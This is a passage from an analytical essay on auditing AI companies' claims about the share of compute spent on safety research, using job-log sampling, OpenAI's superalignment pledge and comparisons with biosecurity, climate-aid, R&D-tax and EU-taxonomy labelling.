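| Topic | Code | What the team ran | Show only the safety part | The rest of the code |
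| Topic | Paper | What the team chose to publish | Publish the one safety result of a capabilities project | Unpublished results |
| Intent | Dated proposal | The reason given when the team asked for resources | Write it to fit the label, or backdate it | Future plans |
| Intent | Approval | Who agreed to pay, and on what grounds | Sign a standard sentence about safety | Discussion of commercial value |
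| Intent | Team mandate | The team's assigned purpose | Make it broad enough to cover anything | Usually little |
| Intent | Budget code | Which budget paid | Charge general work to the safety budget | The amounts |
| Intent | Publication decision | Why the company released or withheld a result | Describe commercial secrecy as caution | The withheld result |
| Impact | Test results | Changes in safety and capability scores | Leave out unfavourable tests | Dangerous abilities and private test questions |
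| Impact | Traces of reuse | That a product's training used the work | Copy the method under another name | The training recipe |

To judge a project's topic, the auditor should rely on the experiments in the code if they don't match the project's description. Software teams also keep a dated history of changes to their code, which can show, for example, that the only safety experiment was added a week before the audit.

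An auditor can check intent by comparing documents written for different readers. A proposal to the safety budget committee may describe a project as a defence against sabotage, while a product plan from the same month lists it as a way to speed up the coding assistant. The motives are then mixed. An approval in a finance system is harder to backdate than a memo, because accountants close the books every month and other people's figures depend on them.

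Publication decisions are useful evidence mainly when caution and commercial interest conflict, as they may have when Anthropic delayed releasing Claude. The auditor could look for test results that the company published even though they made its product look bad, or for results it withheld that would have been good advertising.

To apply the impact criterion, an auditor needs the results of every test the team ran, including the ones it abandoned. The auditor can also repeat some of the tests, as Brundage and colleagues recommend for audits of safety claims. To trace reuse, the auditor can search the configuration files of production training runs for the safety team's data, code or models. Finding them proves that a product team used the work, but not how much it improved the product. Measuring the improvement would take a second training run without the safety team's contribution, which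 a company is unlikely to pay for if the model is large. Finding nothing is even weaker evidence, because an engineer can read a colleague's paper and implement the idea in fifty lines of new code.

Companies have good reasons to keep many of these records from the public, but they could still show them to an auditor. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from company mergers, in which a small "clean team" reads confidential documents and stays out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. Auditors could also work at the company's offices under a nondisclosure agreement, or use AI to summarise material that is too sensitive to share. The public would still have to trust the auditor, but this requires less trust than relying on the company's account of its own work.

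A determined company could fake all these records at once, but making them consistent is harder than writing one false proposal. It needs help from managers, accountants, engineers and product teams, any of whom might report it. Auditors with limited access will still miss some deception. Brundage and colleagues expect less thorough audits to detect honest errors but to be less likely to detect fraud, so a low error rate from such an audit is mainly evidence of careful record-keeping.

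### Computing-job logs

Researchers who use a large cluster submit jobs to a scheduler, software that decides which machines will run each job and when. *Training LLMs on HPC Systems* (2025), a guide to training language models on shared supercomputers, gives an example of the script they submit. The script names the job "800M_model", gives an account to charge, requests two machines with four GPUs each (GPUs are the chips that do most AI computing) and sets a time limit of 20 minutes.

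An auditor can calculate that this job used at most eight GPUs for a third of an hour, or about 2.7 GPU-hours. The name suggests a model with 800 million parameters. But the settings don't show whether the model was for testing a lie detector, trying out a faster training method, or something else. Whoever submitted the job typed in both the name and the account.

The Shanghai laboratory's logs contain much the same information for more than a million jobs from 2023: when each job was submitted, started and ended, whether it finished, what resources it requested and which folder it ran in. To find out what the jobs were for, the researchers had to rely on the division responsible and on details such as job names, and they left some jobs unclassified.

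*Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* uses "alignment" as a category for the stage of development that adapts a model to what users want. One of its examples is adding "TL;DR" to an article so that the model will summarise it. An auditor who searched the logs for "alignment" and counted every match as safety work would include a lot of ordinary product work.

Logs are much better evidence of quantity and timing, because software records these automatically. The auditor can compare them with hardware readings, which the Shanghai laboratory took every 15 seconds. The readings are useful because a GPU-hour in the log is an hour in which a job held a chip, whether or not the chip did any work. In one of the laboratory's programming evaluations, the GPUs were idle for about half of the time, during model loading, data preparation and answer checking.

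Safety work often involves many evaluations, which can leave reserved chips idle, so measuring its share of compute in reserved hours may overstate it. Suppose a company reserves 100 GPU-hours for evaluations and uses the chips half the time, while it reserves 900 for training and uses them 99 percent of the time. Evaluations account for 10 percent of the reserved hours but only 5.3 percent of the hours used. Either measure is acceptable if the company specifies it in its rule and doesn't switch.

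The gap between a job's submission and its start shows how long it waited. Evaluations at the Shanghai laboratory were short and small but waited longest, because most of the machines were reserved for pretraining. An auditor who found that safety jobs waited six hours and product jobs ten minutes would learn something about the company's priorities that its budget might not show. But requests that a manager refuses never become jobs, so the auditor also needs records of those requests.

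AI agents make the logs harder to interpret. If many teams send their agents' requests to one shared model, the scheduler may record a single large job. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes using one classifier to tag jobs on a cluster and another to tag the logs of internal agents and chats. This would be much quicker than reading every record, but people would still have to check a sample of the tags, as they do when a classifier labels papers.

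### A sample of 60 jobs

Suppose a company reports that safety work used 20 percent of its research computing, and that all its jobs are the same size. The auditor draws 60 jobs at random from those booked as safety, and 9 of them fail. The error rate is 15 percent, so the corrected share is

20% × (1 − 0.15) = 17%

A different 60 jobs would probably have given a slightly different answer. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express this uncertainty for a proportion, is

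(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the error rate in the sample, n is the number of jobs and z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. Here it runs from about 8 to 26 percent, which puts the share somewhere between roughly 15 and 18 percent. The company has overstated its safety work, but the sample can't establish whether it did so by a little or by a quarter of the total. With 240 jobs and the same error rate, the interval would narrow to between 11 and 20 percent.

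The company may also refuse to hand over some records. Brundage and colleagues say that auditors should draw adverse inferences if a company refuses access without adequate justification. If it withheld the records of six more of the 60 jobs, the error rate would be 15 percent if all six were genuine safety work and 25 percent if none were. The auditor should publish both rates and use the higher one as the headline figure, because otherwise a company could improve its result by hiding its worst cases.

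So far, the audit can only lower the share of computing counted as safety work, because it samples only what the company booked as safety. Some of the work booked elsewhere is probably safety work too. For example, an engineer who investigates why a chatbot agrees with its users' delusions may charge the time to the product budget out of habit. The auditor therefore also needs a sample from the other 80 percent of the computing.

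If 3 of the 60 jobs in this second sample turn out to be safety work, the company has missed 5 percent of that 80 percent, or 4 percentage points. The corrected share is then 17 + 4, or 21 percent, slightly more than the company reported. The company's mistakes in the two directions nearly cancelled, so an auditor who took only the first sample would have accused it of exaggerating.

The second estimate is less certain because each error in that sample represents four times as much computing. The interval for 3 jobs in 60 runs from about 2 to 14 percent, so the missing safety work could be 1 to 11 percentage points. Even if the auditor found no safety work in the 60 jobs, almost 5 points could be missing. The second sample should therefore be larger than the first. If 12 of 240 jobs were safety work, the range would narrow to 2 to 7 points.

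Real jobs vary widely in size. In one of the Shanghai laboratory's clusters, pretraining made up 3.2 percent of the jobs and used 94 percent of the GPU time, while evaluations made up 92.9 percent of the jobs and used 0.8 percent of the time. A random sample of 60 jobs from that cluster would include about 56 evaluations and 2 pretraining runs, so the auditor would learn almost nothing about how most of the GPU time was used. *SAKURAONE* also found that small jobs were the most numerous and large ones took most of the time.

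The solution is to sample GPU-hours instead of jobs. Suppose the company booked 600,000 GPU-hours as safety. The auditor lists the jobs end to end, picks a random hour from the first 10,000, say hour 3,700, and selects the jobs that contain that hour and every 10,000th hour after it, for 60 selections. A job's chance of being selected is proportional to its hours, up to 10,000 hours, at which point it is certain to be selected. If one job accounts for half of the hours, its label determines half of the result, so the auditor should examine that job separately in detail and sample the rest.

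### OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over the next four years. An auditor would have had to ask several questions before testing that figure, even though it sounded precise.

The announcement didn't give the amount of computing that OpenAI had secured, or explain whether "secured" included chips it had ordered but not received. It didn't set yearly amounts either. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported a source's account that nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. The source gave three possible readings. If the computing secured by July 2023 could deliver 100 units a year, they might work out like this:

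| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent each year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5 percent each year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Very little at first, most in the last year | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 |

After one year, the team should have received 20 units, 5 units or 1 unit, depending on how the pledge is read. The pledge also covered only computing secured by the date of the announcement. If OpenAI's total capacity had tripled every year from those 100 units, it would have had 4,000 units over the four years, and the pledge would have covered 0.5 to 2 percent of them. Anyone who remembered the pledge as a fifth of all OpenAI's computing would have expected at least ten times more than it promised.

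It was also unclear what work the label applied to. OpenAI called the new team its main research bet but expected many other teams to contribute, including by scaling methods up to deployment. It said the new team's work would be in addition to its existing safety work on models such as ChatGPT. An auditor would have needed a rule for separating the new team's work from the existing safety work, especially when one training method served both.

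OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both its leaders resigned. About half a dozen people familiar with its work told Kahn that the team never received anything close to 20 percent. The company reassessed its computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra "flex" computing in between, but managers routinely refused the team's requests. Jan Leike, one of the leaders, wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

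This is strong evidence that the team was short of computing, because several people gave similar accounts and Leike gave his under his own name. The sources disagreed about timing, with five saying that the problems got worse after the boardroom conflict of November 2023 and another saying that they had existed from the start. The evidence that OpenAI broke its pledge is weaker. Other teams' work might count towards it, and the four years don't end until July 2027. Because the pledge set no yearly amounts, the company could still say that it had always meant to use most of the computing in the last year.

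Kahn's account also suggests which records would settle the matter. The quarterly budgets would show how much computing the team was due, the flex requests would show how much more it wanted and who refused, and the job logs would show how much it used. An auditor who had only the logs would see a team of about 25 people using little computing and might conclude that it didn't need more.

In a 2024 letter on Senator Schatz's website, five US senators asked OpenAI what steps it was taking to dedicate 20 percent of its computing to safety research or, if it wasn't doing so, what percentage it was dedicating. According to NDTV, OpenAI replied that it would keep its promise to allocate 20 percent to "safety-related research" over multiple years. That purpose is much broader than the alignment of superintelligence. It could include work on current chatbots, which OpenAI had treated as separate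 in its 2023 announcement, so the company could meet the new version of the pledge without doing any more of the research it had originally promised to fund.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring its models for dangerous behaviour adds roughly 20 percent to the computing used for the inference being monitored (inference means running a model, as opposed to training it). This figure is unrelated to the 20 percent in the 2023 pledge. Developing a new monitor is safety research, but operating one that already works is a safeguard, just as the hundredth RLHF run is ordinary production.

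Counting monitors as safety work can change a company's safety share a lot. If a company uses 5 units of compute for safety research, 10 for monitors, 50 for the inference they monitor and 45 for everything else, its safety share is about 5 percent without the monitors and 14 percent with them. OpenAI also says it now applies its main alignment techniques at more stages of training its most capable models, so more of its training jobs will have both a safety purpose and a commercial one.

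Anthropic's figure for July 2026 is easier to audit than OpenAI's pledge, because its period and total are both defined. Outsiders would still need the rule Anthropic used to decide which jobs were safety work.

### What outsiders may see

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit, each with more access than the one below it. The lowest, limited assurance, takes a few weeks to a few months and focuses on one AI system. The auditor gets the company's organisation chart and written statements but has to accept most of them on trust, which isn't enough to check research labels.

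Moderate assurance would be enough for most of the audit described here. An audit at that level takes months, and the auditor sees samples of training and testing logs and records of the company's computing allocation and decisions, and can interview staff. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate the cost at $1 million or more, and in January 2026 they expected such audits to be feasible by mid-2026. The auditor would still assume that the sampled areas were typical and that nobody was actively concealing anything. An auditor would need the complete computing accounts that come with high assurance to rule out hidden training runs, and Brundage and colleagues thought that level might be possible in early 2027 at the soonest.

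The audits at these levels cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as addiction to AI, and none is designed to check research labels. But they also verify what a company claims about its safety, and a published safety share is arguably such a claim. A company that wanted people to believe its share could therefore ask the auditor to check it.

Chan and colleagues want companies to track how they divide their computing among pretraining, later training, evaluation, experiments, internal use of AI and service to customers. None of these categories is specific to safety. Experiments on deception and on training speed would both count as experiments, so each job would need a second tag for its purpose. Chan and colleagues also propose software to record how researchers spend their time, but its suggested categories, such as writing code and analysing results,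 don't show the purpose of the work either. Their proposed headcount by team would come closer to identifying safety work, because it would count staff such as the trust and safety team separately from the pretraining team.

They consider data on computing highly sensitive because competitors could use it to estimate a company's resources and productivity. They therefore suggest confidential reports to governments, possibly combined into industry-wide totals. Such totals would hide the differences between companies that matter most to an auditor. If five companies of equal size had safety shares of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 20 percent, the public would see an average of 8 percent and couldn't tell which company was at 2.

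Existing rules give outsiders less than these proposals would. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, as Chan and colleagues report. An auditor could use such a description to check whether a dangerous-capability evaluation informed the decision the evaluators had named. But a company can meet this requirement without classifying any of its research.

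The EU's AI Act requires some disclosure of the computing used to train the models it covers. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. Brundage and colleagues list the code, along with SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, among the initiatives that address much the same risks as their proposed audits. The computing figure for one model would help an auditor reconcile the totals, but it wouldn't show how much of the company's other computing went to safety research, or whether the company had labelled that research correctly.

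Outsiders mostly see what a company agrees to show them. In a September letter, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI about an independent audit by METR and Redwood of unauthorised activity by the company's AI agents, including why OpenAI had provided data for only a limited period and whether it had refused any of the reviewers' requests. Before an audit of research labels starts, the company should agree to let the auditor choose the period the data covers and to have the final report list every record the company refused to provide.

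## How similar labels have fared under audit in other fields

Governments and outside researchers have checked labels like these in other fields for years. US rules on dangerous biology research began as a topic list. Donors label climate aid by its objective, and British companies get tax relief for research by documenting what they were trying to find out. The EU's taxonomy of sustainable activities comes closest to an impact criterion because it sets conditions on what an activity does to the environment.

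### Dangerous biology research in the US

Dual-use research is done for a good purpose but could also be used to cause harm. In 2012 the US government told its agencies to look for it in the biology research they funded. A project needed review if it used one of 15 listed agents and toxins and involved one of seven listed kinds of experiment, such as making an agent spread more easily. A researcher could check a project against both lists in a few minutes.

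The list of agents included no coronaviruses. The government added a funding pause in 2014 and a review panel in 2017 for work that might make dangerous pathogens worse, but critics argue that these missed risky projects too. According to the magazine Reason (2025), the National Institutes of Health (NIH) kept funding experiments on SARS-like coronaviruses in Wuhan during the pause, and the panel never vetted them. The panel reviewed only a handful of experiments. Officials have denied that the Wuhan work met the government's definition of restricted research, so the dispute is partly about what the label meant. Critics also chose these projects because they looked bad, so we can't use them to estimate how often the rules failed.

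The usual name for such research is "gain of function". Like "capabilities", the term taken literally covers far more than anyone wants to restrict. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) explains that it refers to any mutation that gives an organism a new or enhanced ability, and that such changes often occur naturally.

Later policies relied more on expected effects. The U.S. government's May 2024 policy covered research that people could reasonably expect to create, transfer or use pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. A year later, an executive order required agencies to revise or replace that policy. According to Stanford University's *Dual Use Research of Concern*, the order applied to research that could have significant consequences for society and would "seek or achieve" one of several listed outcomes.

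The replacement came in July 2026 and bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) lists seven outcomes, including resistance to treatment and wider spread. The policy covers work that seeks, achieves or carries a "substantial risk" of achieving one of them. The risk criterion matters because researchers can produce a dangerous result without wanting it. In 2001, Australian researchers trying to make mice infertile accidentally produced a mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated mice. Neither a test of intent nor a list of human diseases would have caught that project.

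*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), from the federal preparedness agency ASPR, describes the earlier policies as "complex and subjective" and the new one as a single, clear standard. Having one policy is simpler, but reviewers still have to decide which risks are "substantial" and which consequences are "significant". The new policy deals with this partly through procedure. Researchers and their institutions must both attest that a project isn't dangerous gain-of-function research, and an independent board will review projects for all federal agencies.

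Vague terms also hold up research while officials work out what they mean. In June 2025 the NIH suspended work that it thought might be covered, and Cobb reports that the suspension continues until agencies finish their guidance. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports that the policy was due to take effect in mid-November 2026 and that experts fear it will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

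AI topic lists go out of date in the same way. An AI regulator could copy the signed attestations, which give an auditor a named person and a date. But biologists can often measure in a laboratory whether a virus has become more transmissible or more resistant to a drug, while AI researchers have no agreed list of outcomes to test for. A funding ban would also have little effect on companies that pay for their own research. The biology policy leaves work combining AI and biology to a group that will monitor developments, as Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports.

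Another difference is that an AI safety label implies that the work does some good. A biology project that isn't dangerous gain-of-function research is merely permitted, and nobody concludes from this that it protects the public.

### Climate markers on foreign aid

Governments that give foreign aid report their projects to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and score them with "Rio markers". A project scores 2 if a goal such as limiting climate change is its principal objective, 1 if it's a significant objective, and 0 if it isn't an objective. Most developed countries use these scores to report their climate finance to the UN, so a generous score makes a donor look better.

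Adaptation, which means preparing for the effects of climate change, has a separate marker. Borst, Wencker and Niekler (2022) explain that a project qualifies only if its documents state the objective and it includes specific measures to achieve it. This resembles the half-page rule for an AI company, which requires a recorded aim and a check on the work itself.

In *Coding Error or Statistical Embellishment?* (2011), the best-known check of the markers, Michaelowa and Michaelowa examined aid from 21 donors between 1995 and 2007. They searched project descriptions for keywords, coded further projects by hand, and used political data on the donor countries to test whether governments misreported for political reasons. According to a summary by ecbi, about a third of the projects marked as mitigation (reducing greenhouse gas emissions) had no relevance to climate, and nearly three quarters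 did not qualify as mitigation. The marked projects included a festival of love films in Belgium and a project called "savannah elephant vocalisation".

If a donor with that error rate reported 100 mitigation projects, only about 26 would qualify. Roughly 40 of the others would have some connection to climate, so they would be easier to defend than the film festival. Donors can also object that the recoders relied on project descriptions, which may be too short to mention real climate benefits. That probably explains some of the errors, but a longer description seems unlikely to have justified the festival's label.

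The adaptation marker did no better at first. The environmental group Germanwatch checked the first complete set of data, published in March 2012. In *Different Tales from Different Countries*, it reported that about 65 percent of the listed activities were unrelated to adaptation or at least didn't state it as an objective. Only about half of the rest had the correct score, and most of the others were scored too high. Donors had therefore scored only about 17 or 18 percent of all the listed activities correctly.

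The 65 percent combines projects that had nothing to do with adaptation and projects whose documents didn't mention it. An auditor of AI research should report these separately, as wrong labels and missing records, because better paperwork would fix only the missing records. Careless coders would sometimes score a project too low, so remaining errors that mostly raise the score suggest that donors decided doubtful cases in their own favor.

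These figures are old and shouldn't be used to predict an AI company's error rate. Neumann-Noel (2022), in *Climate Aid Reporting*, says existing checks of adaptation projects are small and cover short periods or case studies. Borst and colleagues worked on classifying adaptation projects by machine, which could make it practical to check all of them.

A score of 1 is much like the "mixed" line in an AI company's report, and donors are also tempted to count it in full. Readers therefore need a separate total for each score to compare donors.

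Aid donors benefit from the labels they assign, as do organisations that report AI safety shares. The main difference is that descriptions of the aid were in a database, so two academics could recheck 13 years of it. Outsiders cannot do this for a company if they know only that safety work used 6 percent of its research computing.

### Tax relief for research

The UK gives companies tax reductions or cash payments for doing research and development. To qualify, a project must seek an advance in science or technology by resolving an uncertainty that a competent professional in the field couldn't easily resolve. Claimants must therefore explain what they were trying to do and why nobody already knew how.

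The tax test resembles the suggested rule that RLHF work counts as safety research only if it tests something unknown about preventing harm. The 2017 RLHF study would probably pass the tax test, and a company's routine RLHF run would probably fail. But the tax test has nothing to do with safety, so a new architecture for long inputs could pass as easily as a new way to detect deception.

For years the tax authority, HMRC, paid claims before checking them. TaxWatch's *Are small businesses tax dodgers or tax victims?* describes football clubs that claimed relief on players' salaries on the grounds that the players were taking part in "nutritional research", and businesses that claimed for installing a fridge. New firms prepared claims on commission, and some submitted thousands of implausible ones.

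HMRC first estimated error and fraud in 2020–21 at £338 million, then raised the figure to £1.13 billion after checking a random sample of claims. TaxWatch's *Around £1bn per year lost to fraud and error* (2023) reports that the estimated rate in the scheme for small and medium-sized firms rose from 5.5 to 24.4 percent. An AI company's estimate of its own labelling errors deserves similar suspicion until someone has checked a random sample of its labels.

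Most of the errors were probably not fraud. The blog haskelecon (2026) quotes HMRC's finding that around half of all claims broke the rules in some way, while fewer than 10 percent showed signs of fraud. The rate has since fallen a lot. These estimates come from haskelecon and TaxWatch for the first year, from Bloomberg Tax's *UK Sees Drop in R&D Credit Fraud, Rising Large Businesses Risks* (2025) for the next two, and from HMRC's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) for the rest:

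| Year | Error and fraud | Share of spending on the relief |
|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | £1.13 billion | 16.7% |
| 2021–22 | £1.34 billion | 17.6% |
| 2022–23 | £759 million | 9.9% |
| 2023–24 | £493 million | 6.4% |
| 2024–25 (projected) | £442 million | 5.3% |
| 2025–26 (projected) | £475 million | 5.3% |

The figure for 2023–24 is the latest based on checked claims, and HMRC thinks the true rate could be anywhere from 3.8 to 11.1 percent. For small and medium-sized businesses, HMRC randomly sampled 350 claims, taking proportionally more of the large ones. Of the 334 it had finished checking, 109 (33 percent) included some spending that didn't qualify. Many claims were partly valid, so the estimated error in the scheme for these businesses was only 11.1 percent of the money. An auditor of AI research would see a similar gap between the share of projects with a problem and the share of computing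 with the wrong label.

HMRC also adds an allowance for errors that its staff miss, and an AI auditor could do the same. In the earlier sample of 60 computing jobs, the auditor found 9 that didn't deserve the safety label. If a separate test showed that the checkers catch only four errors in five, the real number would be about 11, and the error rate would rise from 15 to 19 percent.

HMRC believes a compulsory form describing each project has reduced the number of bad claims. But HMRC also stepped up enforcement, and the government changed the schemes, so we can't tell how much the form contributed. HMRC's checks are also slow, and it will probably not report the full effect of the latest changes on 2025–26 claims until its accounts for 2028–29. An AI company could change its products, teams and most of its research methods in that time.

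The government's auditor considers even 5.3 percent too high and has qualified his opinion on this spending every year since 2019–20. He has used a threshold of about 1 percent but is now considering a higher one, because getting below 1 percent might cost more than it saves. An auditor of AI labels should also decide in advance how much error to accept, and should accept less when a label is used to permit a restricted experiment than when it is used to compile an annual statistic.

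HMRC has a big advantage over an AI auditor, because it can open an enquiry without the company's consent and recover the money if a claim fails. An auditor invited by an AI company would have to negotiate access first, and the company may lose only some credibility if its labels turn out to be wrong.

### The EU taxonomy

The EU taxonomy lists economic activities and sets conditions for calling them sustainable. An activity on the list is "eligible", which is a topic label. It becomes "aligned" only if it contributes substantially to one of six environmental objectives, such as limiting climate change or protecting biodiversity, does no significant harm to the other five, and meets basic social standards. Large companies report what share of their sales and spending is aligned, much as an AI developer might report its safety share.

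The conditions are easy to check when they are numbers or dates. Under rules the EU added in 2022, one way for a gas-fired power plant to qualify is to emit less than 100 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour over its life cycle. An inspector can estimate that from the plant's fuel and output. Another route requires, among other things, a full switch to renewable or low-carbon gases by the end of 2035, as EUbusiness explains. That condition is just as precise, but nobody can confirm until 2035 that the owner has met it.

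Austria challenged the decision to include some gas and nuclear power in the EU Taxonomy, and lost in September 2025. According to Mondaq's *Latest developments on the EU Taxonomy Regulation*, the court confirmed that the European Commission has broad discretion to set such criteria where the science and economics are complex. An auditor can therefore establish that a gas plant meets the criteria, but not that the criteria are right to count it as sustainable.

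Mondaq's *EU taxonomy overhaul* (2026) reports that companies have complained since the taxonomy began that its criteria are too complex and difficult to apply, especially those for significant harm. It is unsurprising that the harm criteria are harder, since a company has to show one large benefit but must rule out five kinds of damage. By April 2026 the Commission had issued four notices explaining how to apply the reporting rules, all listed in ESMA's *Technical Advice on selected KPIs under the Taxonomy Disclosures Delegated Act* (2026).

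The EU has simplified its taxonomy twice. Rules that took effect in January 2026 let companies skip the assessment of activities that make up less than 10 percent of their revenue, capital spending or operating spending, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission submits simplified reporting rules to apply EU taxonomy*. They also shortened the list of chemicals companies had to check for. The Commission expected the changes to cut reported data points by 64 percent for non-financial companies and 89 percent for financial ones, according to Mondaq's *EU moves to simplify taxonomy disclosures without undermining green goals*.

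In November 2026 the Commission adopted revisions to the criteria that remove requirements it considered unnecessary or duplicative and clarify how companies can show that they comply. The European Parliament and the member states have four to six months to object. The Brussels Times' *EU taxonomy overhaul clears €1.2 trillion in green investments for scrutiny* (2026) also reports the Commission's figure of €1.2 trillion in capital investment in aligned activities since 2021. Companies therefore use the label widely, but the figure doesn't measure how often an independent checker would agree with it or how much pollution the investments prevented.

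A developer that copied the 10 percent exemption could leave out the work that readers wanted to know about. Safety work used about 6 percent of Anthropic's research computing in the week the company measured, so Anthropic could have omitted the whole category. An exemption for AI research should apply to small projects within the safety total, but not to the total itself.

### Two thresholds for an AI method

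The taxonomy's two conditions suggest a simpler test for AI methods than the excess safety gain. Under the taxonomy, a power plant that greatly reduces emissions but poisons a river fails, because the benefit can't offset the harm. A similar rule for AI might require a method to raise scores by at least 5 points on a safety test and by no more than 2 on a test of general capabilities.

| Hypothetical method | Change in safety | Change in capability | Result |
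|---|---|---|---|
| Training against particular attacks | +12 | +1 | Passes |
| Longer general training | +8 | +10 | Fails on capability |
| Deleting part of the network | −4 | −10 | Fails on safety |
| A very effective safety method | +40 | +3 | Fails on capability |

This rule doesn't need an estimate of how safety scores usually change as capabilities rise, which was the least reliable part of the excess formula. It also rejects the damaged model without a special provision. But it rejects the very effective safety method too, because of a single point of capability. A developer could get around the rule by splitting one method into two papers that each add less than 2 points. I would use the thresholds to decide which methods need a closer look, not to assign the final label.

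The numbers 5 and 2 are also arbitrary in a way that 100 grams is not. Regulators may argue about the right limit for a power plant, but they agree on what a gram of carbon dioxide is and can add up the emissions of a thousand plants. AI researchers have no such unit. Nobody knows how many points on a jailbreak test equal one point on a deception test, or how to convert either into a probability of catastrophe that other researchers would accept.

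The damage from AI research also tends to come later and through other people's work, which makes it harder to measure than what comes out of a power company's chimney. The researchers who studied induction heads would have had to wait three years for their idea to reach NVIDIA's models, then work out how much of the result was due to them.
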